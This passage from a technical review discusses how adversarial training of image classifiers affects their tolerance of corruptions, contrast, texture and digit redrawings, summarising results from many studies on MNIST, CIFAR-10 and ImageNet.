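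| Accuracy on MNIST-C | Mu and Gilmer, ordinary | Mu and Gilmer, PGD | Rusak and colleagues, ordinary | Rusak and colleagues, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered digits | 99.22% | 98.40% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 91.21% | 80.06% | 86.9% | 75.6% |
| Brightness | 97.32% | 44.64% | 88% | 27% |
| Stripe | 91.47% | 62.54% | 88% | 40% |
| Impulse noise | 95.20% | 57.47% | 96% | 55% |
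| Fog | 91.68% | 65.21% | 50% | 63% |
| Rotation | 93.73% | 91.51% | 92% | 92% |
| Edges only | 67.17% | 79.76% | 72% | 84% |

The loss under brightening is large in both studies, and the difference in clean accuracy, which is less than one point, can't explain it. The fog result is less certain. The two PGD-trained networks in the table score about the same, but one ordinary network scores 92% and the other 50%, so adversarial training seems to help or hurt depending on which ordinary network is used for comparison.

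Mu and Gilmer attribute the losses to thresholding. Earlier researchers had found that PGD-trained MNIST networks behave much like the classifier that Jacobsen and colleagues describe, which first rounds every pixel to black or white. If someone adds an amount b to every pixel of an image with a pure white digit on a pure black background, the rounding removes the change completely when b is below 0.5. When b is above 0.5, the background also rounds to white and the digit disappears.

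Lowering the contrast about mid-grey never moves a pixel across the threshold, so it does not affect a rounding classifier. But lowering it about the image's own average brightness, which is about 0.13 on MNIST, darkens the white strokes. Once the contrast factor is under about 0.43, they fall below 0.5 and the digit disappears again. Rounding can therefore produce complete invariance or complete failure, depending on how the contrast change is defined. Rounding at best approximates what some PGD-trained networks do. The two in the table still get 45% and 27% of brightened digits right, although another that Mu and Gilmer tested gets only 10%, which is no better than guessing.

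Tramèr and Boneh also describe thresholding as a good defence against ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST. It should work less well against attacks with a Euclidean limit, which can push a few pixels all the way across the threshold. If thresholding is what lowers accuracy on brightened digits, training against Euclidean attacks should therefore lower it less. Rusak and colleagues found that such training lowered accuracy on these digits from 95% to 72%, compared with the fall from 88% to 27% for PGD training in the ℓ∞ norm.

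In the impulse noise row, the PGD-trained networks did about 40 points worse than the ordinary ones. Impulse noise is pixel noise, but it turns scattered pixels fully black or white, and these changes are too large for the ε-ball. Since the PGD-trained networks also fail on a kind of noise they weren't trained on, their failure under brightening is weak evidence of a special conflict between noise and transformations.

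Training on random noise had the opposite effect. Rusak and colleagues added Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount, to half of the training digits. Accuracy rose from 88% to 98% on brightened digits and from 50% to 91% in fog. Accuracy under a PGD attack with ε = 0.1 also rose, from 55.8% to 73.6%. That ε is a third of the usual limit on MNIST, so this network is much less robust than a PGD-trained one. Its accuracy still improved on both kinds of test, so the loss under brightening comes from the particular way PGD-trained networks resist noise on MNIST.

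Invariance to some corruptions does not reliably produce invariance to others. Mu and Gilmer trained their ordinary network on all but one of 31 corruptions and tested it on the one left out. Average accuracy on the omitted corruption rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. Accuracy improved from 56% to 87% on shifted digits but fell from 91% to 75% on striped digits.

### The frequency explanation

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) proposes a more general explanation for photographs. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and carry the broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves alternate over a few pixels and carry fine detail. Most of the strength of a natural image is in its low frequencies. Random noise is spread evenly over all frequencies,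 so it is strongest relative to the image in the high ones. Blur also acts mainly on the high frequencies, by removing them.

Fog and reduced contrast act mainly on the low ones. For contrast, this follows from the arithmetic. Lowering the contrast by a factor c about the average brightness m changes the image by

Tx − x = −(1 − c)(x − m)

This is a faint negative of the image, so it has the same mix of frequencies, apart from the constant average.

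Yin and colleagues suggest that training on noise, whether random or adversarial, teaches a network to ignore high frequencies and rely more on low ones. The network then classifies noisy and blurred images more accurately, but it has less other information to use when the low frequencies change. They tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with corruptions at five severities. The last two columns divide each accuracy by the accuracy on unaltered images.

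| CIFAR-10-C, average of five severities | Ordinary | Adversarial | Share kept, ordinary | Share kept, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.26% | 87.25% | 1 | 1 |
| Shot noise | 67.73% | 82.75% | 0.704 | 0.948 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.73% | 82.13% | 0.756 | 0.941 |
| Brightness | 94.93% | 87.05% | 0.986 | 0.998 |
| Contrast | 82.25% | 77.00% | 0.854 | 0.883 |
| Fog | 89.97% | 72.63% | 0.935 | 0.832 |

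The gains under noise and blur are large. After allowing for clean accuracy, the loss under fog remains, but the average loss under reduced contrast does not. At the highest contrast severity, however, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports that adversarial training cut accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%, a fall too large for clean accuracy to explain. Training on random Gaussian noise gives clearer evidence of a separate loss, because it hardly affected clean accuracy (93.69%) but reduced average accuracy under the contrast corruption to 57.03%.

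Further tests support the frequency account. When the researchers added waves of equal strength to the images, one at a time, the ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was far less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest. When they added noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

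In the most convincing test, Yin and colleagues used no noise training and instead placed a filter that removes high frequencies in front of a network. Accuracy rose from 72.73% to 89.29% under Gaussian blur, but fell from 82.25% to 69.17% under reduced contrast and from 89.97% to 81.91% in fog. Clean accuracy fell by only four points. Removing fine detail is therefore enough to produce much the same pattern as adversarial training.

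The account is much less useful for repairing the damage. It implies that training on low-frequency noise should help, but a network trained on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog had an accuracy of 46.26% in the heaviest fog, compared with 74.29% for an ordinary network. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) attributes this to the noise destroying the normal statistics of natural images. Yin and colleagues suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because so much of the content of natural images is in the low ones.

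The account also fits other datasets only partly. On MNIST, training on Gaussian noise improved accuracy in fog, where the account predicts a loss. On ImageNet, the predicted losses do appear, and they are severe. Rusak and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 5.8% accuracy in fog, compared with 45.8% for an ordinary one, and 7.8% under reduced contrast, compared with 39.1%. It still had 51.1% accuracy under changed brightness, so it did not do badly on every corruption. But it also did worse than the ordinary network under Gaussian noise (20.5% against 29.3%) and defocus blur (21.4% against 38.7%), where the account predicts gains. Its lower accuracy on clean images may be hiding some of those gains.

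### Raising contrast and lowering it

These benchmarks score each network on all test images. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead counted only the images that a network had classified correctly before the change. They altered contrast with an operation that they call saturation, although it has nothing to do with the vividness of colours. A pixel value v becomes

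sign(2v − 1) · |2v − 1|^(2/p) / 2 + 1/2

At p = 2 the image is unchanged. Higher levels push pixel values towards 0 or 1, until each colour channel is almost pure black and white. Lower levels pull values towards mid-grey. At p = 1, for example, a value of 0.75 becomes 0.625. This change of 0.125 is the largest at that level and about four times the usual ε for CIFAR-10.

| Level p, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 1024 |
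|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.95% | 91.03% | 93.12% | 69.98% | 48.30% | 31.06% |
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 46.96% | 80.97% | 89.16% | 75.46% | 69.08% | 64.64% |

At the highest level, the adversarially trained network keeps twice as large a share of its correct answers as the ordinary network. Zhang and Zhu also stopped training an ordinary network early, when its clean accuracy matched that of the adversarially trained one. That network kept 26.13%, so the advantage does not come from having fewer and easier images to keep. The share kept by adversarially trained networks also rises steadily with the size of the noise used in training, from 41.75% at ε = 1/255 to 64.64% at ε = 8/255. This is the best evidence in the section that robustness to small pixel changes can bring tolerance of a change far outside the ε-ball.

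The advantage disappears when contrast is reduced. Zhang and Zhu describe the decline as similar for all their networks, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarially trained one retained about ten points less accuracy at p = 1 and nine less at p = 0.5. On Caltech-256, a set of larger photographs in 257 categories, it was only two to four points behind. Adversarial training therefore makes networks more tolerant of increased contrast but equally or less tolerant of reduced contrast, a difference that a single score for "contrast invariance" would hide.

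### Changing the contrast before training

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, applied the saturation operation to both the training and test images. For MNIST they did roughly the reverse, smoothing the digits so that the strokes' hard edges gained grey borders. They trained new networks on each version of the data and tested them on the same version, so their experiment does not measure whether any one network's answers stay the same when the contrast changes.

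| Version of the data | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to black and white | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, heaviest smoothing | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
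| CIFAR-10, p = 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |

When images are altered but still show the same things, clean accuracy after ordinary training hardly changes. Robust accuracy after adversarial training, however, varies by 15 points on MNIST and by 45 on CIFAR-10, even with ε fixed for each dataset. Changing the exposure of the CIFAR-10 images, as a camera setting might, also left clean accuracy after ordinary training almost unchanged but shifted robust accuracy considerably.

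An artificial example from the same paper shows how this is possible. Each image has d pixels, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. If the label depends on whether the first pixel exceeds 0.5, noise of size ε can fool the perfect classifier on a share 2ε of images. Rearranging the data without losing information can make the label depend instead on whether the pixels sum to more than d/2. A perfect classifier still exists, but noise can now fool it on at least 1 − 1/(4dε²) of images. With 3,072 pixel values and ε = 8/255, the share rises from about 6% to at least 92%. An invertible change to the data never alters the best possible clean accuracy, but it can make almost any difference to the robustness of the classifier that achieves that accuracy.

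Ding and colleagues looked for the cause in real images but did not find a complete explanation. Saturated pixels lie near 0 or 1, which leaves an attacker less room, but letting the attack go outside the 0-to-1 range barely changed the results. Saturation also moves the classes further apart. But when they reduced the contrast of ordinary MNIST until its classes were exactly as close together as those of smoothed MNIST, networks trained on it were still more robust than those trained on the smoothed version. Thresholding probably contributes, since it works best when few pixels are near the middle of the range.

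A network's robust accuracy depends partly on the contrast of the images in the benchmark, so a high score on MNIST and a low one on CIFAR-10 need not mean that the MNIST network has learned its task more deeply.

### New background colours and unfamiliar contrast

Robey reports experiments, first published in 2020, that include a PGD-trained network among the baselines. In one, the training digits were the usual white on black, and the test digits had random background colours. Both the ordinary network and the PGD-trained one, which used ε = 0.3, ended below 70% accuracy. Their accuracy on the coloured digits fell during training, which suggests they were learning to rely on the black background. A network that also trained on recoloured digits exceeded 99%.

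The other experiment uses SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Robey trained networks on low-contrast photographs and tested them on high-contrast ones. The ordinary and PGD-trained networks both scored slightly above 30%, while networks trained with Robey's method reached nearly 60%. That method trains a generator, a network that takes a photograph and two extra numbers and produces a version with higher contrast. The generator's output is then used as additional training images. A variant that used gradients to search for the most harmful contrast change scored almost 20 points lower than the variants that sampled changes at random. Engstrom and colleagues had similarly found that gradients worked poorly in the search for harmful rotations.

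The gap between 30% and 60% overstates how badly PGD training fails. Robey built the generator using high-contrast photographs from the training set, which the baselines were not trained on. The low-contrast and high-contrast photographs also show different houses, so the test measures how well a network classifies a new kind of photograph, rather than whether its label stays the same when one photograph changes. If the PGD training on SVHN also used ε = 0.3, which is far above the usual limit for colour photographs, it could have produced a poor network. The two experiments do show that resistance to pixel noise gave no visible protection against either change.

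### Shape, texture and what counts as invariance

Texture is harder to vary than contrast, because no simple formula replaces an object's surface without changing its outline. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images with conflicting cues, such as the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People usually label such an image "cat", while networks trained on ImageNet tend to label it "elephant". Training on repainted images made the networks rely more on shape and made them more robust to many distortions absent from their training data.

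The size of that texture preference depends partly on the test images. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) points out that the borrowed texture often fills the background as well as the object, so the images contain much more texture than outline. As the researchers faded the background to white, a ResNet-50's preference for texture fell in proportion.

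Zhang and Zhu tested whether adversarial training also makes networks rely more on shape. They repainted test photographs in the style of random paintings, which disturbs texture and mostly preserves shape. They also cut photographs into four pieces and shuffled the pieces, which disturbs shape and mostly preserves texture. The undertrained network in the table was trained in the ordinary way, but only until its clean accuracy was about the same as the adversarially trained network's.

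| Correct answers kept | Ordinary | Undertrained | Adversarial, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256, repainted | 16.83% | 9.75% | 19.75% |
| Tiny ImageNet, repainted | 7.25% | 7.16% | 18.81% |
| Caltech-256, shuffled | 84.76% | 75.59% | 58.13% |
| Tiny ImageNet, shuffled | 66.73% | 59.22% | 41.08% |

The adversarially trained networks did better than ordinary ones when the texture changed and much worse when the shape was broken up, so they rely more on shape. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) also describes networks trained adversarially on the full ImageNet as more shape-biased. These results also fit the frequency account, because fine texture is mostly high-frequency detail. After Zhang and Zhu removed the high frequencies from Caltech-256 photographs, a PGD-trained network kept 71.1% of its correct answers and an ordinary one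 kept 15.8%.

Networks that rely on shape are still far from invariant to texture. On the repainted photographs, the adversarially trained networks lost about 80% of their correct answers. A cue-conflict score measures which of two cues has more influence. A network can go from relying mostly on texture to relying equally on texture and shape, and still change its answer whenever the texture changes.

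Tolerance of new textures also does not consistently rise with pixel robustness. When Zhang and Zhu raised ε in training from 1/255 to 8/255, accuracy under PGD on Caltech-256 rose from 1.70% to 31.16%, but the share of correct answers kept on repainted images fell from 22.07% to 19.75%. One Tiny ImageNet network trained on single-step attacks had almost no accuracy under PGD (0.01%), yet it kept 15.07% of its correct answers on repainted images, twice the share kept by the ordinary network. Training on altered pixels seems to weaken a network's dependence on texture, whether or not the network becomes robust.

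Augmentation without any attack can also reduce texture bias. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that training with colour distortion, noise and blur reduced it substantially, while random crops increased it. Random crops also made Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network more tolerant of shifts, so the same training choice can improve one kind of invariance and weaken another.

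Few texture tests use images as small as MNIST's. Zhang and Zhu left CIFAR-10 out of the repainting test because its resolution is too low, and an MNIST digit is a flat white stroke with no surface pattern to replace. The nearest equivalent is the edges-only corruption in MNIST-C, which keeps only the outline of the stroke. It is the only corruption on which all three of Mu and Gilmer's adversarially trained networks clearly beat the ordinary one, with 80% to 83% accuracy against 67%.

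## Human-labelled tests of robust models that ignore changes of meaning

The tests described so far change an image without changing what it shows, so a good classifier should keep its answer. If someone redraws a 3 as a 5, the answer should change, but MNIST networks trained to resist pixel noise often still label it a 3, even when the redrawing is small enough to fit inside the ε-ball. This is excessive invariance, which differs from tolerance of rotation. Most of the evidence comes from a few hundred altered digits, and results on photographs are more mixed.

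### Two ways to disagree with people

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines two kinds of adversarial example. Both involve an image x that the classifier labels correctly and an altered image x* within ε of x.

- In a sensitivity-based adversarial example, the classifier's answer changes, f(x*) ≠ f(x), although people's label is assumed to stay the same.
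- In an invariance-based adversarial example, the classifier's answer stays the same, f(x*) = f(x), although people now give the image a different label. An image that people can't read at all doesn't count.

Robust accuracy counts only the sensitivity-based kind.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea of attacking a network's invariance. They found that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's hidden activations, and they attributed this partly to the standard training loss. Their definition of the attack sets no limit on the size of the change. Tramèr and colleagues added a limit because they consider only the network's final answer, which makes an unlimited attack trivial. To attack an 8, the attacker could submit an image of another digit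 that the network already mistakes for an 8.

How the two failures are related depends on how distance is measured. A distance is aligned with human labels if, for every image x, all images with the same label are closer to x than any image with a different label. The paper calls a violation of this condition distance-oracle misalignment, where the oracle is whoever supplies the true label. Pixel distances are badly misaligned for photographs. In one ImageNet example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 19, but random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch perfectly recognisable.

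Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a new human label. With a misaligned distance, some images further than ε*(x) from x still have x's label. If ε is at most ε*(x), robustness within the ball does not protect those images. If ε is larger, the ball contains an image with a different label, and a classifier that keeps its answer throughout the ball gets that image wrong. Choosing a separate ε for each image would not help, because no ball around x contains every image with x's label and none with a different label. Finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the original task, because with one, a classifier could label every image correctly by storing one example of each class and picking the nearest.

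This is a limit on what ε-balls can specify, and it does not prove that every classifier must fail in one of the two ways. A classifier that agreed with people on every image would make neither mistake, though it would still lose robust accuracy whenever ε exceeded ε*(x). Jacobsen and colleagues' linear examples, in which sensitivity and invariance vary independently, also allow a classifier with neither fault.

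### Turning one digit into another

To find invariance-based examples on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues automated the redrawing:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and collect the training digits that have other labels.
2. Make many versions of each by rotating it up to 20°, shifting it up to 6 pixels, slanting it up to 20% and resizing it up to 50%. These changes should leave its label alone.
3. Pick the version closest to the 8. Suppose it is a 3.
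4. Copy over as little of the 3 as will turn the 8 into one.

The last step depends on the norm. For the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels regardless of how much each one changes, the algorithm marks the pixels where the two digits differ by more than 0.5. It then groups these pixels into clusters and tries every combination of clusters. For example, an 8 has to lose the strokes on its left to become a 3, but it doesn't have to match the exact curve at the bottom of the chosen 3. A generative network scores how much each result looks like a digit of the new class, so people don't have to inspect every candidate. Successful images differ from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels on average.

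For the ℓ∞ norm, the algorithm moves every pixel towards the target digit as far as ε allows. It also limits which digits it targets, for example by turning a 1 only into a 7 or a 4.

The attack does not use a classifier, so one set of images can test any number of networks. The researchers made 100 images for each setting. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand, using a pixel editor that enforced the limit.

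### What people saw

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. They were unanimous on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits and almost unanimous on the other two.

| Altered digits | Share that people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The increase from 37% to 88% at ε = 0.4 means the algorithm misses most of the possible redrawings. Within that limit, a person with a pixel editor can turn nearly any MNIST digit into another one.

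The stated criterion for success is that at least 70% of the people who saw an image agree on a new label. The ℓ0 counts don't fit this criterion, because 55 changed digits, 34 unchanged ones and 18 without a consensus add up to 107 rather than 100. An earlier account of the study by Jacobsen and colleagues gives 48 changed digits in its text, which brings the total to 100, but 55% in its table. For ε = 0.3, it gives 14 in the text and 21% in the table. The higher figures probably count every digit whose most common label changed, and the lower ones only those with at least 70% agreement. By either count, people read many of these digits differently after the change.

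### What the networks answered

The next table gives the share of human-relabelled digits for which each network predicted the new label. The ℓ0 defence relies on a sparse Fourier transform. ABS is the defence that models what each digit looks like, and Binary-ABS is a version for digits rounded to black and white.

| Network | ℓ0 | ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
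| ℓ0 defence | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| PGD training, ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| PGD training, Euclidean, ε = 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The undefended network matches the human labels most often in every column. Binary-ABS and the ℓ∞ PGD network, which have the best robust accuracy in the ℓ∞ norm, match them least often on the ℓ∞ images. At ε = 0.4, Binary-ABS has a reported robust accuracy of 60% but matches the human labels on only 8% of the relabelled digits.

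The numbers of images are small, though. The middle column appears to be based on 21 digits, so 33% and 14% would be seven digits and three. The comparison also depends on which undefended network is used. In the earlier account by Jacobsen and colleagues, the undefended baseline matched people on 54% of the ℓ0 digits, slightly less often than ABS or the ℓ∞ PGD network, and on none of the digits at ε = 0.3. The undefended ResNet-18 here does better than every defence, but undefended networks in general do not.

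Comparing networks of the same design gives better evidence. Tramèr and colleagues trained one series with PGD at ε between 0 and 0.4 in the ℓ∞ norm, and a second series with attacks in the ℓ1 norm. In both, the networks agreed with people less as the training noise grew. The unwanted invariance also extended to changes larger than the training noise. A network trained at ε = 0.2 had only 6% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3, so it had gained almost no protection at that size, yet it was more likely than an undefended network to ignore a redrawing at ε = 0.3. Even training with ε below 0.1 made the problem somewhat worse.

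### A certificate for the original label

One of the tested defences is a network that, for 87% of MNIST test digits, provably gives the correct label after any change within ε = 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran this network on all 100 of their automated images at ε = 0.4, including those that people had not relabelled. It gave the original test label on 96% of them but matched the human labels on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 hand-made images, it matched the human labels 12% of the time, which is close to chance.

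The proof is still valid. It guarantees that the network keeps the original label, and the network did. People had relabelled 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones, so a network that never changed its answer would match them on exactly 63% and 12%. Because this network's answer hardly ever changes, these two figures measure how often the redrawing succeeded. They are a reason not to read 87% at ε = 0.4 as accuracy on the altered images, but not a reason to think this defence is worse than any other that is equally stable at that ε.

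### Features that are too robust

Such networks do surprisingly well on ordinary test digits. To give one answer everywhere within ε of a 3 and another everywhere within ε of a 5, a network needs training data in which the two are never that close. MNIST meets this condition because its makers centred and straightened the digits, and the redrawn digits would hardly ever appear in it. But the network must also have learned what Tramèr and colleagues call an overly-robust feature, one that predicts the labels of new digits and persists through changes that people would not ignore.

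They illustrate it with artificial data. Each example has a true class z of +1 or −1 and these features:

- x₁ = z/2, whose sign determines the label that people give
- x₂, which equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2 and −z otherwise
- d weak features, each with average z/√d and variance k

In the real world, k is large. At k = 100, x₂ matches the label 50.5% of the time, so it is almost useless for predicting the label. Collecting and cleaning a dataset removes unusual examples, which the model represents by lowering k to just above 1. At k = 1.02, x₂ matches the label 99% of the time.

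Suppose a benchmark allows noise of ε = 0.99. The classifier sign(x₂) scores about 99%, leaving aside a few randomly flipped labels, because this noise cannot reverse a feature of size 1. The classifier sign(x₁) scores zero, because the noise can always reverse a feature of size 0.5. But reversing x₁ also changes the label people give, so sign(x₁) is right every time and the benchmark marks it wrong. The conflict comes entirely from an ε that is too large, since with ε below 0.5, sign(x₁) would be both perfectly robust and perfectly accurate.

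A possible equivalent on MNIST is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. An 8 uses a lot of ink, so a high count predicts an 8 fairly well within the dataset, but it would be a poor guide to digits drawn at other sizes or with other pens. Noise of 0.4 barely affects the count because nearly every pixel is close to black or white. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) describes a similar fault, which it calls over-robustness, in networks that classify the nodes of artificial graphs.

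### Adding rotations and shifts to the training

If overly-robust features depend on MNIST digits being neatly presented, less tidy training data should make them less useful. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by combining a spatial attack with a pixel attack during training. For each digit, they drew ten random combinations of a small rotation and shift, ran 40 steps of PGD on each result, and trained on the most harmful one. At test time, they ran 100 steps of PGD on every combination of rotation and shift in their grid.

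As ε grew, the networks became less robust to the combined attack. The researchers had expected this, because moving the digits around brings different classes closer together, until the networks are trained to give the original label to images that people would read as another digit. On the redrawn digits, they agreed with human labels more often than networks trained on pixel noise alone, but with large ε they still agreed less often than an undefended network.

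Training for invariance to rotations and shifts also made the networks ignore the redrawings less. This suggests that robust networks are not simply "more invariant", since such training should then have made them ignore the redrawings even more.

The classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white has too much invariance of one kind and too little of another. If each pixel may change by up to 0.4, an attacker can draw a new stroke at brightness 0.4 on the black background and fade an old one from white to 0.6. People may well read a new digit, but rounding restores the original image. Jacobsen and colleagues give an example in which a 1 and a 4 become identical after rounding. Yet resistance to noise does not make either this classifier or Engstrom and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network more tolerant of shifts. The redrawing tests measure whether a network ignores changes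 that it should notice, so they provide no evidence that it ignores harmless changes such as shifts.

### Training on the redrawn digits

A more direct remedy is to add redrawn digits to the training data. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, used the published algorithm to make 500 of them and had ten people label each one. They tested on hand-made digits from the earlier study. The table compares the human labels with the algorithm's labels, which are those of the starting digits.

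| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 0.3 | Agreement with people on redrawn digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD, then redrawn digits with original labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| PGD, then redrawn digits with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both together, with human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Using the original labels is harmful because it trains the network to classify an 8 redrawn as a 3 as an 8. Human labels work better, but if the network is trained on the redrawn digits after PGD training, it loses much of its robustness. Compared with PGD training alone, training on both together lowers accuracy under PGD by about ten points and raises accuracy on the redrawn digits by 13.

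That is a better compromise, but the combined network still agrees with people less often than the ordinary one does. The scores under attack and on redrawn digits each come from about 100 images, so gaps of a few points mean little. Rauter and colleagues also report 87% and 76% partway through the combined training, but the scores fluctuated a lot, and picking a good moment afterwards makes the method look better than it is. The 500 training digits, all made by one algorithm, are a small sample of the ways to redraw a digit.

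### Photographs within the usual limits

The MNIST results involve much larger changes than the usual CIFAR-10 limit allows. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks had become robust to changes that large. They expected the same trade-off on photographs once stronger defences existed, and suspected that some CIFAR-10 defences aimed at ε = 32/255 were already too invariant.

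The conflict already shows up in training at half that size. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, raised ε from 8/255 to 16/255 in standard PGD training on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy fell from 81.12% to 64.93%. They attribute such falls to images like an attacked frog that partly resembles a deer but is still labelled "frog" in training. Their own method trains the network to keep its answer when a perceptual measure keeps the attacked image close to the original. When an attack is likely to alter what people see, the method lets the network's answer move part of the way towards its prediction for a more heavily altered version. They report better robustness than earlier defences at both values of ε. No person labelled the attacked training images, so the method relies on the network's own predictions to detect when the meaning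 has changed.

Even at 8/255, some attacks change what people see. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, then labelled the 2,629 attacked images the network got wrong. The researchers judged 727 invalid, meaning the original label no longer fitted. If people got all the other attacked images right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%.

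The attack accounts for only part of that missing 10%. People's accuracy on the 2,629 attacked images was about 64%, which the researchers describe as 25% below their accuracy on the unaltered versions. People must therefore have misread more than a tenth of the originals too. The estimate is rough because only three people, all from the research team, labelled the images.

For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same label, which differed from the original one. For example, an attack might have made a picture of a horse look like something else to both. This is the reverse of excessive invariance, because the network changed its answer when people did and the change was counted as an error in the robust accuracy. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49%. The study couldn't have found many failures of the MNIST kind, because nobody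 checked the 7,371 images on which the network kept its answer.

### Photographs without a pixel limit

Outside the ε-ball, ordinary networks can ignore changes of meaning at least as much as robust ones do. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, started from a photograph of one class, such as a goose, and moved it step by step towards a photograph of another, such as a terrier, choosing directions that left the network's confidence in "goose" unchanged. The final images looked like the terrier, but the network still classified them as geese. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the final images differed from the target photographs by at most 0.046 per pixel on average. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the figure was 0.746, and the final images sometimes showed traces of the goose.

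If a network calls a picture a goose, but the picture is within 0.046 of a terrier, it is also a sensitivity-based adversarial example for the terrier. The ordinary network's blind spots are therefore largely its known weakness to noise, found by starting from the goose instead of the terrier. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 looked worse on a different measure. When the researchers mixed the starting photograph with pairs of final images, its average confidence in the original class was 0.83, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary network. For a vision transformer, the average was lower with adversarial training (0.59) than without it (0.68). No panel of people labelled any of these images.

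*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) did use human labels. It searched for images that differed as much as possible from a reference photograph while keeping a network's response for the photograph's category, such as "cup", nearly the same. Then 25 people tried to name the category from 12 options. They recognised the images made for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 significantly more often than those made for an ordinary one. The gap narrowed but did not close when the search maximised differences in the network's deeper layers instead of in the pixels. By this test, the changes that a robust network ignores are closer to those that people ignore than an ordinary network's are, which is the opposite of the MNIST result. The two results can both hold, because the images in this test came from a generator trained on natural pictures and had no ε limit.

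Robust models are closer to people, but a large gap remains. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images, each of which two robust ImageNet networks confidently labelled differently, for example as a golden retriever and a container ship. Sixty people chose between the two labels. The four networks used to make the images each matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other people predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

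The average had to be 50%, because whenever one network of a pair agrees with a person, the other does not. But no network did better than the others. A network that classified the images as people do would have scored about 86%, which would have lowered the others' scores. Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the images, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among those 17, networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often. Reznik and colleagues tested no ordinarily trained networks, so their results can't show whether adversarial training widened or narrowed the gap.

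## Measurements inside the network

Most of the experiments so far score only a network's final label. A network can give an image the same label after a rotation for two reasons. The network's internal features may hardly change, or they may change a great deal and still lead to the same label, for instance because some features detect upright 7s and others detect tilted ones. Both kinds of network would have the same rate of invariance. If pixel robustness and invariance shared a cause, it should show up in the features, but so far it mostly hasn't. Adversarial training and shift-invariant designs tend to alter features differently, and equally robust networks can be insensitive to very different aspects of an image.

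### Accuracy without invariant features

*Learning robust visual representations* reports that, in networks trained to recognise objects, the activations (the outputs of internal units) are not stable under the transformations commonly used for data augmentation. A correct label on a transformed image is therefore poor evidence that the network's features are invariant.

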